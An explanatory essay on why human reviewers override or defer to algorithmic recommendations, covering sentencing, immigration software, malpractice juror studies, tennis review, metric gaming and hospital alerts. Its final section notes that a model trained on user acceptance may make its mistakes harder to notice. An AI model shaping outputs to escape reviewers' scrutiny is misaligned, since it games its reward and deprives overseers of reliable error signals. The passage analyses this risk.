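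Like the Allegheny researchers, the court had credible accounts of pressure but no count of the decisions that pressure had changed. Judges' award rates drifted down in the early 1980s, but the government was tightening disability decisions in general during those years, so the decline can't be used to estimate the reviews' effect.

### When Congress began watching sentences

Overrides fell more clearly in federal sentencing. From 1987, guidelines gave judges a recommended range of prison terms for each case, and a judge who went outside the range had to explain why. Congress passed the Feeney Amendment in April 2003 to make sentences below the range less common. It required courts to send their reasons and other documents to the US Sentencing Commission, which had to give Congress access to them on request. The Justice Department also had to either tell Congress about below-range sentences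 or adopt a policy for challenging them. Many judges took this as a threat to keep files on them individually.

The Commission's figures show that the share of sentences within the recommended range, a kind of agreement rate, rose from about 65% in the 2002 fiscal year to about 72% in the first months of the 2004 fiscal year. These figures include reductions that prosecutors requested, so they don't measure judges' behavior alone. Freeborn and Hartmann (2010), in *Judicial Discretion and Sentencing Behavior*, tested the amendment's effect statistically and found that it reduced downward departures. The main dissent, in Schanzenbach's (2005) *Have Federal Judges Changed Their Sentencing Practices?*, is that Congress passed the law on shaky evidence that judges had become more lenient. If that is right, the amendment reduced a kind of override that had not become a growing problem.

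However, besides monitoring judges, the Feeney Amendment required appeals courts to review departures afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge, which made lenient sentences more likely to be overturned. Judges could have been responding to that risk rather than to the monitoring.

Later events suggest that the legal changes mattered more than the reporting. In January 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory and struck down the stricter review by appeals courts, but courts still had to send their sentencing documents to the Commission. Over the following year, the share of sentences within the range fell to about 62%, lower than before the amendment. Reporting therefore wasn't enough to keep judges within the guidelines once they were free to leave them, although it may have limited the fall.

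None of these cases isolates the effect of monitoring. In Allegheny County, monitoring came with a default and a required approval, at the Social Security Administration with a warning, and in the federal courts with a greater risk of reversal. Judging by workers' accounts, being watched probably leads some reviewers to accept recommendations they think are wrong, even when nobody has set a limit on overrides. But no study has measured how much the override rate falls when an organization adds monitoring and changes nothing else.

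## Who is blamed for overriding, and who for going along?

Monitoring affects reviewers mainly through the consequences they might face for a mistake. A reviewer can wrongly override the AI or miss its error, and employers, courts and the public don't always punish the two equally. After someone is harmed, they tend to blame a reviewer less for going along with the AI than for overriding it. In experiments, mock jurors have generally judged doctors more harshly for wrongly rejecting an AI's advice than for wrongly following it. But some people rely on AI less when others can see them doing it, so the fear of blame can also raise the override rate.

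### What each outcome costs the reviewer

Take the underwriter from the first example, whose model recommends refusing a credit card.

| | The model is wrong (the applicant would repay) | The model is right (the applicant would default) |
|---|---|---|
| **Underwriter overrides and approves** | The customer repays. The underwriter had to justify the decision and gets little credit, because the account looks like any other. | The bank loses money on a card its model advised against, and the file names the underwriter. |
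| **Underwriter accepts and refuses** | The applicant goes elsewhere, and the bank probably never learns of the mistake. | The bank avoids a loss, and nobody asks about the file. |

An underwriter is likely to get into trouble for wrongly overriding the AI, but not for missing one of its errors. Most of the damage from a missed error falls on the applicant.

When missed errors do come to light, a reviewer can shift some of the blame to others. Suppose the model recommends approving a credit card, the underwriter agrees, and the customer defaults. The underwriter can say that the bank chose the model, that its developers made the mistake, and that most colleagues would have accepted the same recommendation. None of these excuses works for a wrong override, because the developers and the managers who bought the model can say that the model was right and one person ignored it.

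Bail decisions provide some evidence that people value this kind of protection from blame. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Albright (2026) in which recommendations of leniency affected judges' decisions even when the underlying risk information stayed the same. A judge who follows a recommendation to release a defendant can point to it if the defendant commits another crime.

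An asymmetry can arise even if the penalties are equal, because one kind of mistake may be easier to find. Suppose a company audits overrides more closely than acceptances, and discovers 40% of wrong overrides but only 10% of missed errors. Under the threshold rule, a reviewer who cared only about avoiding the penalty would then override when at least 80% sure that the AI was wrong, rather than 50%.

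### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

Some software makes it harder to reject a recommendation than to accept one. The UK Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases for officials to act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials and other documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. According to its report *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, which makes it easier to switch to accepting a recommendation than to switch to rejecting it.

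Explaining an override in writing takes time, as it did for the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, and leaves a record of the official's reasoning that someone can criticize later. An official who accepts a recommendation leaves no such record, even if they never thought about the case. Privacy International argues that little stops officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations.

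The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's information regulator, that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects" and that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation if they think the action is inappropriate (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). Accepting a recommendation does not make the action happen, because staff still have to enter it in another system. The Home Office also said that IPIC only suggests which case an official should work on next, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International disputes that the tool is this limited, because the training materials mention bail conditions, deportations and the settlement scheme for EU citizens.

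The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool, but it was deciding whether the ministry could keep parts of the documents secret, so it did not need to test how the forms affect officials. The two accounts of the forms could also both be true, because a ministry can set no target and sincerely encourage rejections while its software makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. Computer Weekly reports that Privacy International later filed a 94-page complaint about IPIC and a second tool, alleging that "design nudges" lead staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The Home Office could test this by requiring officials in some offices to explain acceptances as well as rejections, then comparing their rejection rates with those in other offices.

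*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, endorses the advice that clinicians should record their reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation, and that "the system recommended it" should not count as a reason.

### Where jurors put the blame

Few malpractice cases over medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers ask members of the public to imagine being on a jury. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and gave each one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision,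 with higher scores meaning less blame.

The patient comes to harm in every version, so the doctors who accept the advice have missed an error and those who reject it have made a wrong override. The averages, from the 1,356 people who passed the checks, were:

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends the standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| AI recommends the unusual dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

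The scores reflect separate penalties for rejecting the AI's advice and for departing from standard care. Of the two doctors who gave the standard dose, the one who followed the AI scored 5.77 and the one who went against it scored 4.55, a difference of 1.22. The difference between the two who gave the unusual dose was also 1.22, so rejecting the AI lowered a doctor's score by about 1.2 points whatever the treatment. The same comparison for the dose shows that departing from standard care lowered the score by about 0.7 points. A doctor who overrides a standard recommendation incurs both penalties, while one who overrides an unusual recommendation is penalized for rejecting the AI but gets credit for standard care, which offsets most of that penalty.

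Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table shows both penalties for each group, calculated from the published averages.

| Group | Penalty for rejecting the AI | Penalty for departing from standard care | Cost of overriding a standard recommendation | Cost of overriding an unusual one |
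|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| US adults, 2023 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

All four groups penalized the doctor who overrode a standard recommendation. In the later experiment, no group distinguished much between accepting and rejecting an unusual one, but the test for this was lenient because it treated any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as unimportant. German adults were the only group that cared more about standard care than about the AI. For German physicians, the penalty for departing from standard care was too small to distinguish from chance.

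Among US adults, the penalty for rejecting the AI was only about a third as large in 2023 as in 2020. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI, but the two studies also worded the question differently.

These ratings apply only after a patient has come to harm. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is extremely confident a standard recommendation will injure a patient still has good reason to override it, because preventing the injury also prevents the lawsuit. The legal incentive to go along is therefore strongest when a doctor has doubts but can't be sure, which is also when a second opinion from a human would be most useful.

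### Radiologists who contradict the AI

Experiments that asked people for verdicts on radiologists, rather than ratings, found a similar asymmetry. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes research led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, a radiologist failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the story did not mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed.

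The share of participants who sided against the radiologist was therefore about 6 percentage points lower when the AI had made the same mistake, and almost 20 points higher when the radiologist had contradicted a correct AI. Sharing the mistake helped the radiologist more when participants also learned how often the AI wrongly reports that a scan is clear. Only a third of them then sided against the radiologist who had missed the bleeding along with the AI. Bernstein says that people who know an AI makes mistakes are also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

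Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a later study, from March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors considered the same brain scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it as abnormal. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterward. The radiologist missed the bleeding in both versions, but nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

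The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, although the participants were different people. An independent first reading may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing. The study did not examine why, but jurors may have seen the first reading as proof that the radiologist had used their own judgment, or they may have given credit for the extra work. Reading every scan twice takes time that a radiologist with a throughput quota may not have.

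Without that protection, a radiologist worried about lawsuits has a reason to accept flags that are probably false. Accepting one usually leads to another scan or test, which a patient is less likely to sue over than a missed hemorrhage. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the study, told Penn State that contradicting an AI has become too risky for radiologists because they can expect it to be held against them if they turn out to be wrong. Their caution causes patients anxiety, discomfort and unnecessary follow-up care.

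### What tennis umpires did when a machine could reverse them

Professional tennis has much better data than medicine on how people behave when their mistakes become public. From March 2006, players at some tournaments could challenge a line call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system, then showed the crowd on a stadium screen where the ball had landed, and wrong calls were reversed. Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's matches played before players had this right with 589 played after. Because Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in both periods, they could check calls that nobody challenged.

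In these matches the machine overrules the human, and the umpires and line judges never see a recommendation before they make a call. The study therefore bears only on the fear of visible error and can't show whether people become reluctant to override an AI.

When their calls were subject to review, officials called more close balls in, but they were about as accurate overall. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The overall error rate within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 points, which could easily be chance.

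The most likely explanation is that the two mistakes have different consequences. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was really out, the point is normally over. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision. Officials shifted toward mistaken "in" calls, which were easier to correct, even though players got them reversed more often. Reviews corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line, compared with 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so officials were apparently not just trying to minimize the number of times Hawk-Eye showed they were wrong.

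After a public correction, officials also shifted their later close calls in the same match away from the mistake they had just made. The shift was larger if they had wrongly called a ball out.

Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, which weakens the comparison. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments with matches from both periods, the difference between the changes on either side of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Hawk-Eye may also have taught officials where balls really land, and the study can't separate the effect of that learning from the effect of embarrassment.

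### When agreeing looks bad

An evaluator judging a worker's ability may see frequent agreement with an AI as a weakness. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They could win a contract extension if a human resources evaluator gave them good feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they overrode its recommendations more often, which made their work worse overall.

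The workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI help, so ignoring good advice could only hurt them by that standard. They still ignored it because they feared that relying heavily on the AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment. Reassuring the evaluator about the workers' strong track record did not remove the effect. In another of Almog's experiments, image concerns led people to disregard AI recommendations even though other people's opinions of them did not affect their pay.

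The jurors and the evaluator were judging different things. A juror looks back at a single decision that harmed someone and already knows that the AI was right. Almog's evaluator looked at a pattern of decisions to predict future work, and an employee who always agrees with the AI might seem easy to replace with it. The same reviewer can face both kinds of judgment, for example from a manager at a yearly appraisal and from a lawyer after an accident.

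Reviewers may also fear blame from the person their decision affects. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which 242 experienced managers rated a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm. About 60% of them used its rating when it was high, but about 42% did when it was low. The researchers linked this reluctance to worry about damaging the relationship with the employee, not to doubts about the algorithm's quality.

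If the algorithm gave equal numbers of high and low ratings, these managers' overall override rate would be about 49%, which would not show the 18-point gap between their override rates for high and low ratings. Letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating. But letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised the share who used a low rating to 63%, apparently because they then felt they understood it. Managers may find it easier to defend a low rating to an employee if they helped set up the calculation.

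### The moral crumple zone

Going along with a system protects a reviewer only if other people accept the excuse, and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that they often don't. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the pilots in a confusing situation they had seldom practiced, yet much of the public discussion focused on their errors.

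Similarly, when a reviewer has only a few seconds per case, the organization can say that a person made the final decision, although that person had no real chance to catch the error. Doctors seem to expect to be blamed in such cases. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview study about psychiatry, one participant imagined a psychiatrist who trusts the machine and whose patient then dies by suicide, and concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault".

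Doctors have no completely safe legal choice either. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision, which would include a decision to follow bad advice. It adds that doctors may also become liable for ignoring AI if using it becomes part of standard care. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI use as a possible factor.

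If people blame a reviewer equally for wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly going along with it, the reviewer's safest course is to be right as often as possible. But that takes time and information. A reviewer who has neither, and expects blame for any harm, has a reason to choose whichever decision is least likely to lead to a complaint, even if it is wrong.

### The RaDonda Vaught case

A prosecution in Tennessee shows how a routine override can look after a patient dies, although the machine was a medicine cabinet with no AI. In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient due for a scan. Vaught could not find the drug because the computerized cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override function, which lets nurses take out drugs that are not on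 the patient's approved list, and searched again by the first letters of Versed. She mistakenly took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing, and Murphey died after receiving it.

Vaught said that overriding the cabinet was part of nurses' daily work, and that Murphey's care alone had involved at least 20 overrides in three days. A hospital medication safety officer testified that technical problems with the cabinets had ended some weeks before the death. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years of probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital.

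The override was a central part of the prosecution's case, but Vaught had also missed the vial's warning that the drug causes paralysis and had left the patient unmonitored. So the conviction doesn't show that a jury would punish someone for an override alone. Vaught's override also differs from a reviewer's disagreement with an AI because it bypassed a safety check, which is the role the reviewer is supposed to fill.

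The case is still a warning about hindsight. Nurses used overrides at the cabinet to get patients their drugs without delay, but after the death, investigators started from the one override that had preceded a fatal mistake and asked why the nurse had made it. A reviewer whose employer tolerates or encourages overrides can't be sure that a court will see them the same way. Many nurses publicly objected to the prosecution, and some warned that it would make people afraid to report their errors.

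### When blame lowers the rate and when it raises it

Blame lowers the override rate when reviewers expect to be judged after harm has occurred by people who trust the AI or regard its recommendation as normal practice. Forms and audits that single out overrides lower the rate further. Blame raises the rate when an employer values independent judgment, or when a reviewer has to face the person the recommendation would hurt. It should also raise the rate if an organization gives reviewers enough time to find errors and holds them fully responsible for the ones they miss.

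Both effects can occur in one job. Suppose a customer defaults, and the bank reprimands the underwriter who approved the card against the model's recommendation. Refusing now looks safer to the other underwriters, because a refused applicant can't default. They will approve fewer of the applicants the model would refuse, and may also refuse more of those it would approve. If an applicant the model had recommended defaulted, they could partly blame the model, but if they refuse the card, they won't have a default to explain.

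In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the model recommended 700 for approval and 300 for refusal. Underwriters refused 10 of the 700 and approved 30 of the 300. If the reprimand led them to refuse 30 and approve 10 instead, the bank would issue 680 cards rather than 720, but the override rate would still be 4%.

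## How do people meet the number without doing what it stands for?

Underwriters who refuse more applicants after a colleague's reprimand have changed their decisions, but a team can also meet an override target by changing only the record. If Team A has to cut its override rate from 4% to 2%, it can let more errors through, or it can keep making the same decisions and leave half of its overrides uncounted.

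### Five ways to lower the recorded rate

| Method | How it could work at Team A's bank | Is it documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, then correct off the record | An underwriter accepts the refusal, then asks a colleague to issue the card by hand | In a similar form: some Amazon warehouses hid hours in their time records |
| Change the inputs | An underwriter enters a higher income until the model recommends approval | Only plausible, though call screeners in Allegheny County experimented with inputs |
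| Relabel the override | An underwriter logs a judgment call as one that policy required | Only plausible as a way to meet a target |
| Send doubtful cases elsewhere | An underwriter refers the file to a team with a separate dashboard | Yes, for self-driving cars, though the motive is unclear |
| Narrow what counts | A manager stops counting approvals with a reduced credit limit | Yes, at Apple |

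The first method can be better for customers than obeying the target. An applicant whom the model wrongly refused still gets a card, perhaps a day late. But the bank's log lists the refusal as accepted, so the people who work on the model may never learn of the error.

Changing the inputs does more damage, because a false income stays in the file and may affect later decisions about the same customer. The bank could also detect it, because underwriters nudging applications over the 680-point cut-off should produce unusually many scores just above 680 and unusually few just below. The experimenting in Allegheny County may only have been a way to learn how the tool worked.

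Recording discretionary overrides as mandatory helps meet a target only if the target excludes mandatory overrides. The federal probation officers who mislabeled overrides recorded mandatory ones as discretionary, for no obvious reason, and only text mining revealed it. An officer who had a reason to mislabel overrides could probably go unnoticed for a long time.

Sending cases to another team lowers the override rate slightly less than it seems to, because each case also leaves the total. Team A would have to send away 21 of its 40 overridden cases to get below 2%. Sending cases away may be good practice if the other team specializes in difficult files.

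An underwriter can do any of these four things without a manager's help, but changing what counts as an override usually requires a manager, who may be judged by the same number.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers do these things to meet an override target. The best measurement of gaming under an AI-related target comes from a quota for using AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that built an AI assistant to search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. The company opened the assistant to all staff outside production in March 2025, and only 14.8% tried it in the first month.

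From March 31, the CEO's office required each of these roughly 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the quota got a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly. The quota got people to try the tool. By the end of June, 59% had used it at least once, but 41% had never sent a query.

Those who used the assistant mostly aimed for the target of 200 queries a month. In a typical month, 12% of them sent exactly 200, and only 5% sent more than 220. They also sent more queries near the end of the month, when each of the last few workdays accounted for 7–8% of the month's total, compared with about 3% for each workday in the first half.

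Gong and colleagues had the text of every query. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same person that month, and used a language model to identify personal or off-task queries. Together these made up 31% of the total. The true share of padding could be higher, because these checks would miss pointless work questions that had been reworded, or lower, because some exact repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer.

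After three months, branches told headquarters that the quota took up too much time, and in July headquarters cut it to 100. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight more by December. The other 15 kept enforcing 200 for the rest of the year.

This uneven rollout let Gong and colleagues separate the effect of the lower target from everything else that changed at the company. They estimated

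Y = α + λ + β·L + ε

Here Y is the number of queries an employee sends in a month, α is that employee's usual level, λ is whatever affects the whole company that month, such as a holiday, and ε is everything else. L is 1 if the employee's branch has switched to 100 and 0 if it hasn't, so β is the effect of switching. Suppose staff at one branch send 40 fewer queries a month after it switches, while staff at branches still on 200 send 10 fewer over the same period. The estimated effect is then a fall of 30 queries a month.

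The method assumes that, without the switch, use would have changed by about the same amount at both groups of branches. Gong and colleagues can't prove this, but use had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, and neither the makeup of a branch's staff nor its earlier use of the assistant predicted when it would switch.

Switching to the lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30% of the average. Repeated and off-task queries made up 26 of the 29, or about 90%. Useful queries fell by about 3, with a margin of error of roughly 9 either way, so the loss may have been zero or as many as a dozen a month. The estimated loss was somewhat larger in a version of the analysis that allowed each branch its own trend.

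People still aimed for the number after the change, but less closely:

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who hit the target exactly | 12% | 11% |
| Users who exceeded it by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 31% | 18% |

Sales also rose by 7% among the more than 500 salespeople whose results the researchers could see. This result is less certain than the fall in padding because the salespeople worked in only eight branches and the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, although the estimate stayed close to 7% when the researchers dropped any one branch. The rise is also hard to explain by saved time alone. If each abandoned query had taken two minutes, a salesperson would have gained about an hour a month. Gong and colleagues suggest that the rush before the deadline may have crowded out sales work, or that people started using the assistant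 for better things, but they can't separate these explanations with their data.

The study applies to override targets only by analogy, because it concerns a minimum for using AI rather than a limit on disagreeing with it. An override target is probably easier to game, because a pointless query takes effort and leaves text that someone can read later, while accepting a recommendation without reading it takes no effort and leaves no such text. A pointless query mostly wastes time, but carelessly accepting a recommendation can deny someone a loan or medical treatment.

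Amazon saw similar behavior in 2026 with Kirorank, an internal leaderboard that ranked staff by their activity on its AI coding platform. Some employees had AI agents perform unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking, and the company shut it down, according to Tilo (2026) in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. Amazon said the leaderboard had never been a formal or approved tool. In October it published a memo that called measures such as AI usage "deeply flawed". It kept them anyway, arguing that they had correlated well with results and should continue to do so for some time, although this is the kind of past correlation Goodhart warned about.

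### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how often a car left autonomous mode, along with the miles driven. A "disengagement" meant that the technology had failed, or that safety required the test driver to take control immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A driver who takes over is in effect overriding the car.

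Readers could compare companies from the first reports. Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times* lists 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles for Google, or one every 1,244 miles, and 967 in 1,337 miles for Mercedes-Benz, or one every 1.4 miles. A year later Google's project, by then called Waymo, promoted its own figures in *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017), which presents a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles as a "marked improvement" in the technology.

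By 2019 the press was using the disengagement reports to rank companies, as the title of MacRumors' *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* (2019) suggests. Apple had about 872 disengagements per thousand miles and Waymo had 0.09. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) never endorsed such rankings. Its press release on the last year of data before the rules changed, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), still warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

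Apple's disengagement rate depended heavily on what it counted as a disengagement. Between April 2017 and June 2018, its self-driving cars had 76,557 disengagements in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. In July 2018, Apple began reporting only "Important Disengagements", which might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. It reported 28 of these over the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) gives these figures. The reported distance between disengagements grew more than 6,000-fold, presumably almost all because of the new definition.

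Apple may have had a good reason for the change. Its drivers had to take over whenever they met a construction zone or an emergency vehicle, but the state's definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. Apple may have been reporting thousands of events it could have left out. It had also asked the DMV to "amend or clarify" the reporting rules, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks California DMV to Make Changes to Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies* (2017). Whatever the motive, Apple's 2,005 miles was not comparable with another company's figure.

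Waymo used a more elaborate filter. After a takeover, it simulated what the car would have done on its own, and left the event out if nothing bad would have happened. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* defends this approach, arguing that companies tell safety drivers to take over if they have any doubt, and a government report shouldn't make them afraid to. That is a strong argument for leaving out harmless takeovers, but the filter lets the company decide, using its own simulator, how close the car must come to an accident before a takeover counts.

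A company can increase its average miles between takeovers by driving more on highways, where takeovers are usually less common than in crowded cities. Suppose a car needs one every 1,000 miles in the city and one every 10,000 miles on the highway. If the company does 80% of its driving in the city, it will average about 1,220 miles between takeovers. If it does 20% there, it will average about 3,570 miles with the same software.

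Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports that Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, said the metric was leading companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places. Vogt had an interest in saying so, since Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco. Companies could also leave the state. Claims Journal (2020) reports that Arizona and Florida became centers for testing partly because they did not require disclosure. But both states also had different regulations, so avoiding the reports was probably one of several attractions.

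Human drivers started an average of 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, some of them only out of caution, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). A company could therefore have greatly improved its figures by making drivers hesitate to take over. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring by disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive" and puts pressure on the people in the cars.

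There is little direct evidence that companies told drivers to delay taking over in order to keep the number of takeovers low. The nearest case is at Tesla, where test drivers said supervisors told them they had taken over too soon, and some felt that keeping their jobs meant letting a risky situation continue. But The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* attributes this pressure to lost data, since an early takeover kept Tesla from learning what the car would have done.

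Waymo and Cruise, the companies with the best disengagement rates, became the metric's best-known critics. In 2020 Waymo said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, three years after citing it as a sign of progress. Cruise's Kyle Vogt called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. A year later, The Robot Report wrote that Cruise had announced an average of 28,520 miles per "reportable disengagement" in 2020, with none in the last three months. Both companies had good arguments against the metric, but neither could easily ignore a number that investors and journalists were using to rank them. The transportation lawyer Jim McPherson told Claims Journal that some of the objections seemed disingenuous, because companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

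California dropped the reports in new regulations adopted on April 28, 2026. The California State Assembly paper sets out what companies have to report instead:

- system failures in which a test driver took over
- driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and need a person to move them
- hard braking during tests, meaning a deceleration of more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second that slows the car by 3 meters per second or more, on roads with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour
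- total miles traveled

Apart from hard braking, these requirements also cover cars in commercial service, which the disengagement reports left out. Some provisions of the new regulations take effect later than others, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The new measures should take some pressure off test drivers, because a takeover made only out of caution no longer counts against the company. Sensors can measure hard braking without anyone deciding whether it was necessary. But companies can still game the rules. They judge what counts as a system failure, and they can reduce the hard braking they have to count by testing on slower streets, which the braking rule doesn't cover. A company could also program its cars to brake just gently enough to stay under the threshold, which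 would be dangerous if a car needed to stop quickly.

### Hospital alerts that doctors ignore

Hospitals have the opposite problem, because overrides there are so common that a fall in the rate can be a real improvement. Prescribing software warns doctors about risky doses and drug combinations, usually by applying fixed rules rather than AI. Doctors override an alert when they prescribe the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports that numerous studies have found they often do so.

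Many of these overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 alerts about drug interactions at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 60% of them, even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings. The researchers randomly picked eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68% of the 496 to be appropriate. The other 32% put patients at risk of harm such as a dangerous drop in blood pressure. A cap on overrides could have prevented appropriate overrides as well as harmful ones.

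For some medications, few alerts are clinically relevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* checked 382 cases against patients' records, covering 20 medications whose alerts doctors frequently overrode. Only 28 of the alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The share across all the hospital's alerts may have been higher, since the researchers deliberately looked where they expected to find useless ones.

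Suppose a hospital's software issues 1,000 alerts a month, 300 of them useful. Doctors override all 700 useless alerts and 60 of the useful ones, an override rate of 76%. If the hospital removes 600 of the useless alerts, doctors override 160 of the remaining 400, and the rate falls to 40%. Doctors still override the same 60 useful alerts, but the software interrupts them 600 fewer times a month, and they may pay more attention to the rest.

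Suppose the hospital instead orders doctors to cut their override rate to 40% without changing the software. They would have to accept 360 more alerts. At most 60 of those could be useful, so doctors would change at least 300 prescriptions that had nothing wrong with them.

Removing useless alerts and narrowing the definition of an override both take cases out of the count, but only removing alerts reduces the work. Once a hospital removes a useless alert, the doctor no longer has to deal with it. Apple's drivers still had to take over at construction zones after the company changed its definition, but Apple stopped reporting those takeovers.

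A hospital needs to know which alerts are useless, but it can't determine this from a high override rate alone. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function. The researchers checked the records behind 289 of these overrides and judged only 29% to be appropriate. A hospital that switched off its most frequently overridden alerts without reading any patient records could therefore remove warnings that doctors should have followed.

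## What happens when an AI system is trained on whether people accept its output?

A hospital that switches off its most frequently overridden alerts is using doctors' reactions to decide what its software shows them. An AI company can do this automatically, by training a model on which of its outputs people accept. The override rate may then fall even if nobody puts pressure on the reviewers, because the model has become more accurate or because its mistakes have become harder to notice.

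### How an acceptance changes the model

The training repeats a loop:

1. The model produces an output, such as a loan recommendation or a line of code.
2. A person accepts or rejects it.
3. Software turns that reaction into a reward, for example 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection.
4. A training program adjusts the model to make outputs like the accepted ones more likely, and the updated model starts the loop again.

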